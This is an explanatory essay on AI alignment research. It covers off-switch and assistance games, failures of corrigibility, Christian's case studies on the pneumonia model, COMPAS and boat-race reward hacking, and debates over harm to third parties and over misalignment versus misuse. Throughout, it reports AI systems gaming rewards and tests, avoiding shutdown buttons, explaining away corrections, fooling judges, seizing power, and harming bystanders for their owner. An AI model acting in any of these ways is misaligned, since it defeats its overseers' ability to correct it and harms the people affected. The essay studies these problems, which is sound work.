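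The original game also assumes that answering the machine's questions takes none of the human's time or effort. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops this assumption and two others to see whether the machine stays "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. The paper describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. Such a robot would be safe but nearly useless. An optimal machine therefore skips some questions, and the human then has no chance to object before it acts.

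Repeating the game causes a different problem. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the human says "off" to the machine's first idea. The human might still like its second, and switching off would give up the other 99 rounds, so the machine sits idle for one round and then tries again. A designer who thought of this problem could fix it with a small change. Freedman and Gleave found that they could restore obedience by letting the human also answer "wait", so that "off" meant the machine had nothing useful left to offer.

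They also found the way these machines failed somewhat reassuring. The disobedient ones mostly paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. That may matter more for preventing catastrophes than strict obedience does. It is unclear how far this holds outside these small games, and they call for more research on it.

### When the machine has the wrong idea

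The theorem also assumes that the machine starts with roughly the right odds. In the earlier example, the human errs 20% of the time. If the machine puts the chance of the action being good at 95% when it is really 80%, it calculates that acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7.3, so it acts without giving the human a say. The harmful action then goes ahead 20% of the time instead of 4%.

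A machine could also become this confident through learning. The more it learns about someone's preferences, the less reason it has to ask. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It matters little if what the machine has learned is right, but if it's wrong, the machine may explain away any correction. Freedman and Gleave imagine an assistant convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner asks for chocolate, the assistant attributes the request to a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

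The worst case is a machine that assigns zero probability to the truth. Learning multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. A machine that starts out certain that *b* is worthless will spend the whole budget on *a*, just like the machine with the fixed objective.

Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is and tells the machine what to do. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign for a minus, so that the machine values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human says. There is a one in twenty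 chance that the machine is faulty and the risky action loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2. Adding an off-switch changes nothing, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

If the designers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the human can do better, gaining 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. This fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the human is able to press the button. Carey tries rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. With a large reward, it shuts down even when it is working properly. With a reward equal to what it would otherwise have received, the result depends on whether avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse or better off.

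Carey's objection seems to me the most serious one. People need an off-switch for when everything else has gone wrong, but the incentive in Theorem 1 is reliable only if the machine's beliefs and values are already sound. Carey would prefer to rely on one small module that engineers have verified.

### When the machine knows more than the person

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. Russell worked on this paper too. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the machine knows whether the deletion code is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

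| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a rational human says yes only on version 2.0, where the code is worth +2 on average, so the average over both versions is 1. The pair can do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The human can then infer from any question that the code is new, and say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0. This plan averages 1.75. Even though the human makes no mistakes and the machine shares the human's interests exactly, the best plan has the machine run code without asking half the time.

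The human gains from this on average, but serving people well no longer always means letting them decide, as it did in the original game. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer at no loss if the human has all the information it has. A machine that has all the human's information never needs to defer. An AGI with more sensors and faster computation than its user would be closer to the second situation. Giving the human more information, or the machine less, would not reliably restore deference, because in some games it makes the machine defer less often.

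Some researchers have responded by building deference into the machine directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a 2025 paper, proves that a small set of added objectives guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, but argues that the machine needs incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities as well as uncertainty. (With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.) It adds that a machine should not try to get itself switched off, and should still do its job well the rest of the time. Designers have to write any added objectives correctly, which brings back some of the old difficulty, but a short list is easier to check than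 a complete account of human preferences.

### From toy games to Minecraft and chatbots

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, most with about ten possible goals. Planning while uncertain about the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and the machine also needs a realistic model of how people behave.

Laidlaw and colleagues, again including Russell, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns them both 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing, because early guesses about where blocks should go are usually wrong. The team's own method, AssistanceZero, separately predicts the house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions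 to plan.

Working with a simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

Players particularly liked how the assistant took corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. An assistance game should work this way, but the correction came only after the assistant had made the mistake. In Minecraft, removing a wrong block takes one click. An AGI that learned by correction in the real world could do things that nobody can undo, and the people affected might not be the ones correcting it. The study measured how much the assistant helped its user and included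 no outsiders.

A shortcut the team tried also shows how easily the old problem returns. To make learning easier, they rewarded one version of the assistant only for its own actions. They warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions. It would have no reason to fool the user, whose opinion would not affect its score, but it might still have a reason to fool the judge, because the judge's verdict is a fixed objective during training.

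Other researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an agent that keeps updating its guesses, in ordinary language, about what its user wants. This helped it act on users' preferences in three kinds of open-ended task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) covers when an agent should stop and ask a question. Its users are simulated, but the agent's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulator, which makes the test more realistic.

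*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a limit on what a machine can learn by watching. For example, a cook may need the large pot for soup but be able to make pasta in either pot. If the machine starts with even odds and pasta cooks choose a pot at random, seeing the cook take the large pot raises the probability of soup only to 2/3, however rational the cook is. But a pasta cook who knows the machine is watching can deliberately take the small pot. Either choice then reveals the dish, and no one is worse off. The paper proves that a single round of this mutual reasoning is enough in games where every goal has an action of its own, but some doubt remains when one action is best for several goals.

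### What "provably beneficial" promises

Russell calls his aim "provably beneficial" AI. In conference slides, Russell (2017) proposed defining a formal problem, assuming that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, and proving that the human is better off with the machine than without it. Versions of this theorem exist for simple assistance games. Russell cites a proof that a machine which solves such a game has non-negative value for the human, under certain assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs. This proof fits the expected-effect reading of "safe", applied to the person in the game.

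For real machines, *Human Compatible* instead aims for a theorem that, however intelligent a machine's parts become, its behaviour will with very high probability be very close in value to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. Russell says that "very high probability" is usually the most anyone can prove about machines that learn, and that such a theorem is a long way off for intelligent machines in the real world. Even this theorem would not rule out harm, because the best possible machine might still make mistakes that hurt people.

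Any such proof depends on its assumptions. The main ones are these:

- the machine's starting beliefs give some weight to what people really want;
- its model of how people behave, including how they go wrong, is accurate;
- it can't do better by changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy;
- its software solves the game that the designers had in mind.

Formal verification may help with the last of these. The others are claims about people, and engineers can only check them by observing people. Russell therefore went too far when he said in a 2024 talk that developers who do their job right won't have to test their systems, because the systems will be safe by construction. In *Human Compatible*, he had compared the problem to assuming that a steel beam is perfectly rigid, which is safe only when the real beam bends very little. Nobody yet knows how much real people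 differ from the humans in these games.

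## What does Brian Christian's account of machine learning add?

Russell argues mostly from models and thought experiments about machines that nobody has built yet. Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, went looking for faults in machines that people had already built. Christian (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*, tells what researchers wanted from particular machine-learning systems, what they got, and how they found out. (Machine-learning systems find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer has written out.)

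The book's three parts cover systems that make predictions (Prophecy), systems that learn by collecting rewards (Agency), and teaching machines what people want (Normativity). In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian said he had started with a hunch that making a six-parameter parole formula fair and making a language model with 100 billion parameters safe were the same project. About half the people he talked to disagreed. If he is right, small and fairly dull systems can provide evidence about AGI.

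### Prophecy: the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recall that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients the network scored 0.86 on a standard measure, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

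The project had also trained a less accurate model that produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes taking the rule to the project's doctors, who decided that it was probably a true pattern. Asthmatics noticed trouble with their breathing early and got to hospital sooner, and doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that was keeping them alive.

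The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing, and they knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without asthmatics. They abandoned it anyway because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care, and the network would then recommend sending them home too. The team instead used logistic regression, which was less accurate but easier to check. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

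About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to some of the same data with a newer kind of model. It draws a separate graph of risk for each fact about the patient, and for some pairs of facts, and adds the results. A doctor can read each graph and redraw it if it looks wrong. The model was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, so on this problem a readable model no longer had to be less accurate. In the new model, a history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower risk, presumably for the same reason as asthma. Caruana believes that the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, without anyone knowing. Slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, add obstructed airways to the conditions that appeared to lower risk.

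More data of the same kind would not have helped, because every hospital that treats asthmatics well produces the same pattern. To learn how asthmatics do without treatment, researchers would have to withhold it from some of them, which Caruana rules out as unethical in another set of slides.

Caruana also points out that the unrepaired model is the right one for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. Whether the model is correct depends on what people use it for. People would buy an AGI because it can do almost anything, so its maker would have no single use to check it against.

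### Prophecy: who counts as harmed by a risk score?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Christian reports, in a passage reproduced in SuperSummary's study guide *The Alignment Problem*, that ProPublica checked this and agreed. COMPAS was right 61% of the time for both groups, but its mistakes differed between them.

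*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why both sides had their facts right. Suppose half of the 600 people in Group A will reoffend, and a quarter of the 600 in Group B. A score has 80% precision in both groups, meaning that 80% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend. It also labels high-risk 80% of the people in each group who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
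| People who reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| High-risk label, and they reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| High-risk label, but they don't reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| People who don't reoffend | 300 | 450 |
| False-positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 30/450 = 6.7% |

A person who is not going to reoffend is three times as likely to get a high-risk label in Group A as in Group B. Chouldechova's general formula is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

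where FPR is the false-positive rate, *p* is the share of the group who reoffend (the base rate), PPV is the precision and FNR is the share of reoffenders that the score misses. In the example, the last two factors come to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for Group A and 1/3 for Group B, so the false-positive rates have to differ.

A designer can make the two rates equal only by giving up something else. To raise Group B's rate to 20% while still catching 80% of its reoffenders, the score would have to wrongly label 90 people high-risk instead of 30, and its precision in that group would drop to 57%. To lower Group A's rate to 6.7% at the same precision as now, the score could label only 100 people high-risk and would miss 220 of the 300 who reoffend.

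In the Florida data that ProPublica collected, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and the share of reoffenders flagged were equal for both groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false-positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which widened the gap.

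Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities. They ask for three things:

- a score of 30% means a 30% chance of reoffending in either group;
- people who will reoffend get the same average score in both groups;
- people who won't reoffend also get the same average score in both groups.

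A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can meet them approximately only if it comes close to one of those cases. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a court that replaced the software with a panel of judges would face the same conflict.

These percentages lead to harm when a court acts on them. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a longer sentence to anyone labeled high-risk. If the label adds 12 months, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in Group A and 0.8 in Group B. This extra time counts as external harm because the defendant neither sells nor uses the score. A crime by someone the court released because of a low score is also external harm. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly calling someone low-risk is from 2.6 to more than 15 times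 as bad as wrongly calling someone high-risk. If detention prevents the crime, a court trying to minimize total harm would detain anyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending at a ratio of 2.6, and anyone above about 6% at a ratio of 15.

The designers of a risk score therefore have to choose between reasonable definitions of harm, because no design satisfies all of them when they conflict. The same would be true of an AGI that advised courts, lenders or hospitals, unless it could predict people's behaviour perfectly. The theorem does not cover every kind of harm, though. Preventing a robot from running over a cyclist, for example, does not conflict with any definition of fairness. How much the conflict matters also depends on what people do with the score. Chouldechova mentions a score that the US federal courts use to direct help to people at high risk, so being labelled high-risk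 there can be a benefit.

The data is also a problem, because COMPAS's makers wanted to predict crime but the records show arrests. Christian points out that criminals who avoid arrest appear in the data as low-risk, while people in heavily policed areas appear as high-risk. If police then use the predictions to decide where to patrol, they make more arrests in those places, and the next round of data seems to confirm the predictions.

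### Agency: the boat that went in circles

In reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what earns reward, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a case where that decision went wrong.

OpenAI's researchers were training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. They assumed that the score would be a fair measure of racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the program scored 20% more than human players. Someone who looked only at the score would have missed this obvious fault and thought the program was an excellent racer.

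The targets act as shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for making progress. DeepMind (2020) explains that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless the designer builds them in a particular way. In Christian's favourite example, Danish researchers in the 1990s rewarded a virtual bicycle for getting closer to its destination and later found it riding in circles. If each metre closer earns a point, a lap that takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres away again earns 10 points. Taking away a point for each metre in the wrong direction fixes this, because a lap then earns nothing. Russell and others worked on the theory behind this in the 1990s.

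This fault has a known fix, but fixing one fault can introduce another. A DeepMind program that beat people at many Atari games scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get through a long series of obstacles before earning any points. Researchers added a reward for seeing something new, and the program went on to play most of the game. Another group tested a program with a similar reward in a maze containing a television screen. The program stopped in front of the screen and stayed there because the picture kept changing. Christian calls fixing rewards "whack-a-mole" and agrees with Russell that people shouldn't write them by hand.

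### Normativity: learning a backflip from people's choices

If people can't write down a good reward, a machine might learn one from their judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for fairly complicated behaviour. (Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, is not Brian Christian.) Earlier researchers had trained machines on human ratings, but on much simpler tasks.

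The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Hardly anyone could write a formula for a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. The method repeats three steps:

1. The robot tries things out, and a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of clip that people pick.
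3. The robot learns by reinforcement to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

The predictor estimates the chance that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 as

exp(*R*₁) / [exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)],

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, it expects the person to pick clip 1 about 73% of the time. When people's choices don't fit, training adjusts the rewards. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings standing for the chance that one beats the other. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is.

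Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. On the Atari games, about 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which the team calculated would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They describe the method as a version of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences.

This method went wrong when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, because the predictor then captured only part of what people wanted. In Pong, one program learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training, as the program's behaviour changed.

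A detail in the paper's appendix matters more for outsiders. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard scoring penalty for using too much force in the simulated robots' joints, because a person watching a clip can't see the forces. This was harmless in a simulation, but it shows that comparisons can only teach a machine about things the judges can see. If a factory robot's work looked perfect in the clips while its waste poisoned a river outside the frame, the judges would reward the robot.

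Developers have since used the same approach to train chatbots, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. An answer earns the reward if it looks right to the person judging it, and some of these answers will be wrong.

### What Christian concludes

The last chapter of the book begins with Christian waking up in a sweat at his father's house on Christmas Eve. The thermostat was in a colder room, so it had kept heating his. It had worked perfectly, but its reading was a poor guide to the temperature of his room.

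Christian uses the story to warn about models in general, by which he means formal and often numerical descriptions of what exists and what people want. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, he says people are in danger of handing control of the world to these models, rather than to AI itself. People can act on a model and forget that it left things out. The pneumonia network modelled who dies under existing care, COMPAS modelled arrests, and the CoastRunners score modelled racing.

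Christian told Wiblin that he was more hopeful than not, and his book ends with the hope that future systems will understand people's intentions as well as their explicit commands. He thinks people are not yet ready to rely on models to that extent, but that doesn't imply they never will be.

### How the cases bear on Russell's argument

Christian's account is not fully independent of Russell's. Christian is an affiliate of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, as CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021) mentions. But other researchers documented the cases Christian describes, some of them before Russell made his argument, and the cases do not depend on Russell's theory. The reviewer in *Book review*, on the Alignment Forum, doubts that a superintelligent machine would necessarily try to control the world. The reviewer expected vague abstractions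 but found a book mostly about ideas that had passed practical tests.

The boat race closely fits Russell's account of the standard model. The score did not count finishing the race, so the program did not finish it. Learning from comparisons is a partial version of Russell's remedy.

With the pneumonia model, Christian adds a problem that Russell's argument doesn't cover. The researchers trained the model to predict deaths and it predicted them well, so the objective wasn't at fault. The harm would have come from using a correct prediction to make a decision that changed the conditions behind it. Building in uncertainty about what people want would not have helped, because even an assistant with correct information that doctors want asthmatics to live would have sent them home if it treated asthma as protective. COMPAS shows a different problem, which is that people can want incompatible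 things, even if a machine learns exactly what everyone wants.

On the other hand, the cases are no evidence for Russell's fear that a capable machine will resist correction. The boat couldn't stop anyone from changing its reward, and the pneumonia network had no information about the project it was part of, so it couldn't resist being cancelled. These were weak systems that their makers could switch off at any time.

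Christian also noticed that the usual theoretical picture of one human and one robot doesn't match the way companies sell AI. In the 2021 interview he described paid access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, as a kind of first AGI product. Its users could not retrain it at will, and OpenAI could cut them off. A user who finds a fault in a product like that has to persuade the company to fix it, and an outsider harmed by the fault may not know which product caused it.

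### Are these just old bugs?

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that these are old faults in primitive systems and that engineers have fixed them. Doctors can now correct the asthma pattern by redrawing a graph, and designers know how to write a shaping reward that doesn't encourage going in circles. The pneumonia team caught its problem before the network was used on patients, and the boat and the backflip were simulations. Of the four main cases, only COMPAS affected real people, and engineering can't fix it because the obstacle is mathematical.

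The specific faults are easier to fix than the general kind. Much newer coding models that learned to recognise their tests were using the boat's trick in a different setting. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, the GPT-OSS family carried the habit over to other problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 family. These results are evidence against such cheating being inevitable, but a developer would still have to test each new model to find out how prone it was to cheat.

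Christian chose his cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often machine learning fails. They underrepresent systems that worked as intended, which are more numerous. They also leave out faults that no one has found, which biases the selection in the other direction. For example, the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia data went unnoticed for about two decades.

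The cases are therefore poor evidence that a harmless AGI is impossible, but better evidence that good engineering alone does not make a system harmless, because each repair needed someone to notice the fault and decide what the system should have done. Once Caruana's team knew about the asthma rule, they could correct the logistic regression by changing one number. They knew about the rule only because someone on the project had also trained a less accurate model that people could read.

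## Can an AGI that serves its user well still harm others?

A machine can do exactly what its user wants and still harm someone else. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a woman called Harriet who has forgotten her twentieth-anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening. Her robot, Robbie, has already delayed the secretary-general's plane with "some kind of computer malfunction" so that Harriet can go to the dinner, which also delays everyone else on the plane.

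In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if its goals fit its operator's, and socially aligned if they fit the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising politics, and leaves it running. The model is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit also point out that Russell and Christian both define the alignment problem by what "we" want without making clear who "we" are.

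### Loyal robots and altruistic robots

A loyal robot considers other people only as much as its owner does. If Harriet cares about them, Robbie has a reason not to interfere with planes. If she doesn't, he might also steal from strangers' bank accounts. One proposal is to make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for any harm Robbie does, as most American states do with dog owners. Russell replies that Robbie would take care not to get caught. For example, a fine of 10,000 deters a theft of 1,000 only if the chance of being caught is above 10%, and a more capable robot can lower that chance.

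A robot that serves only its user, Harriet, could be unpleasant for other people even if it never broke the law. It would push into queues whenever it could, and walk past someone having a heart attack to keep her ice cream from melting. If Harriet were a sadist, it would look for ways to hurt people because that would please her.

Russell also describes the opposite case, a robot that gives everyone's needs equal weight. Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch, and her robot, Robbie, tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Such a robot would rarely put its owner first. Nobody would buy one, so nobody would build one, and the people in Somalia would get no help either.

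As a compromise, Russell suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on what she paid, and having society compensate her when it needs him elsewhere. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog review called *Russell’s Human Compatible*, objects that any extra weight on Harriet brings the first problem back. Suppose five people are ahead of her in a queue and each takes two minutes, while her own shopping takes four. Pushing in saves her 10 minutes but makes the others wait 20 minutes longer in total. Robbie will wait if he counts everyone equally, but will push in if he counts Harriet more than twice as much as a stranger.

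A reader's comment under the review suggests solving this by distinguishing between making people worse off and failing to make them better off. Robbie could then cook for Harriet instead of flying to Somalia and still refuse to delay a plane. This fits the usual meaning of external harm, since a robot that stays at home has not harmed anyone in Somalia. But Robbie would need to know what counts as making someone worse off.

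Hanson also thinks Russell imagines a world where only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the others would watch for cheating and act together to discourage it, and robot servants would cause no more trouble than clever human ones. That seems right for harms that the victims' robots can detect, but people without robots would have less protection. Some harm would also remain even if robots behaved no worse than human servants, who sometimes steal.

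### Losing customers is different

Suppose an AGI shows a bakery how to make bread more cheaply, and the bakery next door loses its customers. If this counted as external harm, almost no useful product could avoid it, and the perfect-safety assumption would be false by definition.

Korinek and Balwit define an externality broadly, as an effect on others that they did not agree to and that the beneficiary does not compensate them for. This covers the second bakery's loss. But economists classify losses through market prices separately, as pecuniary externalities. If the second bakery has to cut its price from 5 to 4 on 100 loaves, it loses 100 and its customers gain 100. If the AGI disabled the bakery's ovens instead, the bakery would lose its sales and the customers would lose their bread.

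The fairest way to judge the assumption is to count only harms such as sabotage, fraud, theft, injury and pollution, and to leave out losses from honest competition. Korinek and Balwit reach a similar result, though they do call a rival's loss an externality, one that society permits as long as competition benefits consumers and the firms obey the law. Price effects can still be serious. Korinek and Balwit include AI that displaces workers and lowers wages across an economy, which a government may well want to address even if nobody has cheated.

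### Would obeying the law be enough?

Some legal scholars want developers to build AI systems that obey the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describe systems that refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Robbie's trick with the plane is an example of illegal means. An article in Lawfare contrasts these systems with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to the people they work for and will break the law to help them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, applies the idea to private users as well as governments.

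A law-following Robbie would leave the plane and the bank accounts alone, but he could still push into queues. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a wider problem: some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when machines do them at great speed or scale. A diner who books two restaurants and cancels one is a nuisance, but a million assistants that each book ten and cancel nine could ruin the restaurants, even though no single booking would be illegal. Russell expects legislatures would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up.

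*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI that knows all the world's laws and financial information, and has the goal of "maximum profit legally", would find loopholes. Some would be beyond human understanding, so nobody would know to close them. The paper calls it an open question whether machines can treat the law as binding on them instead of as a list of penalties to avoid, partly because AI agents tend to game whatever test researchers set them.

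### "Home free"?

In *If We Succeed*, Russell argues that overcoming every technical obstacle, both to capable AI and to his own kind of beneficial machine, would not necessarily leave us "home free", because people would still have to agree on good designs and make sure that nobody uses bad ones. He is fairly hopeful about agreement, since one company's failure can damage its whole industry. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because a Dr. Evil who wants to take over the world could remove the "safety catch" and end up destroying the world instead.

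Russell compares this to malware, which governments have not managed to stop. In *Human Compatible*, he cites an estimate that malware and cybercrime have had more than two billion victims and cost about $600 billion a year.

Russell's villain is dangerous mainly because he loses control of a badly designed machine. A villain whose machine works properly poses a different problem, which better alignment could make worse.

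### Misalignment or misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) present this question as a dilemma. They define AGI as much better than people at every kind of intellectual work, and assume that it could overpower humanity. A misaligned AGI may do so, because it would probably seek power as a means to its other goals. If the AGI is aligned, the people it obeys can use it to dominate everyone else. The authors take this second point from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that full alignment just means carrying out the operators' wishes, good or bad.

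They don't think the dilemma follows from the meaning of "alignment", because a machine can be aligned with different people. A machine that serves only Harriet gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but a machine could instead serve everyone whose interests matter morally. They also distinguish a machine whose goals match its operators' current goals from one whose goals change with theirs. The second is less likely to turn against its operators, but the operators can also use it for long and complicated crimes. They therefore describe a trade-off between these two risks that depends on how the machine is aligned and who controls it.

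They think the trade-off is probably real for current methods. Developers train language models with feedback from people or other models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The same methods can give a model other aims, and a little extra training can undo its refusals. The developers of constitutional AI, one such method, acknowledged that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it, but its developers can retrain it however they like, and a government could force them to.

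Better alignment can reduce the total risk from an AGI even if it makes misuse more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a poorly aligned AGI has a 10% chance of taking over and a 1% chance of serving a catastrophic misuse, and that better alignment changes these to 2% and 4%. The total risk falls from 11% to 6%. The perfect-safety assumption is true only if both chances are zero.

The weakest step may be the claim that catastrophic misuse is very hard without alignment. Causing a single disaster requires a machine to obey only once, whereas running a dictatorship requires it to obey for years. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that partial alignment might make misuse possible without removing the danger of takeover. They are more hopeful about social measures, many of which should reduce both dangers, such as slowing the race between developers, independent risk assessments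 before release and identity checks on customers.

### What a machine must know to refuse

One reply to the dilemma is that developers can train a machine to help its user with everything except harming people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that developers try to do this, and that GPT-4 refused some requests even from its own designers. They add that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably resist it very well.

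But AI safety researchers also want machines to be corrigible, which means that they accept correction, so people can fix them if their goals are wrong. A machine that accepts correction from anyone will accept it from a thief, so it has to identify who is entitled to give it orders and detect when that person has been replaced, bribed or threatened.

An AGI also has to judge what the user intends. An engineer and a poisoner might both ask how air moves through an office building. Suppose a million people ask a question like this and 100 of them mean harm. A very good system might refuse 99 of the 100 and wrongly refuse only 1% of everyone else. It would then turn away 9,999 innocent people and help one poisoner. Stricter refusals might stop that poisoner too, but would make the system less useful. A patient attacker could also split the job into harmless-looking questions and put them to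 several systems, none of which would receive the whole plan.

An AGI can also harm others when neither it nor its user intends to. A farmer who asks for the best irrigation plan may not know that it will dry up a neighbour's well. The AGI can refuse or change the plan only if it has information about the groundwater and the neighbour, and checks how the plan would affect them.

Refusing a request can also wrong the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a developer's idea of harmlessness can interfere with the loyalty that agency law expects of someone who acts for a client. Lawyers and brokers owe their clients loyalty, but that doesn't entitle them to commit fraud for a client. So clear cases are manageable, but an AGI still needs a way to decide unclear ones.

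### When people want different things

A machine that knew everyone's wishes and cared about them equally would still sometimes have to act against someone. Russell notes that this can happen even when everyone wants the same thing, such as to rule the universe.

Suppose an AGI controls a town's flood gates, and a river is about to burst its banks. It can save two of three districts by flooding the other. The districts rank the options like this:

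| District | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Flood South | Flood East | Flood North |
| South | Flood East | Flood North | Flood South |
| East | Flood North | Flood South | Flood East |

Two of the three districts would rather flood North than South, two would rather flood South than East, and two would rather flood East than North. Whichever district the machine floods, a majority would have preferred that it flood another. The Marquis de Condorcet found this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under mild conditions, no voting rule short of dictatorship avoids the problem in every case.

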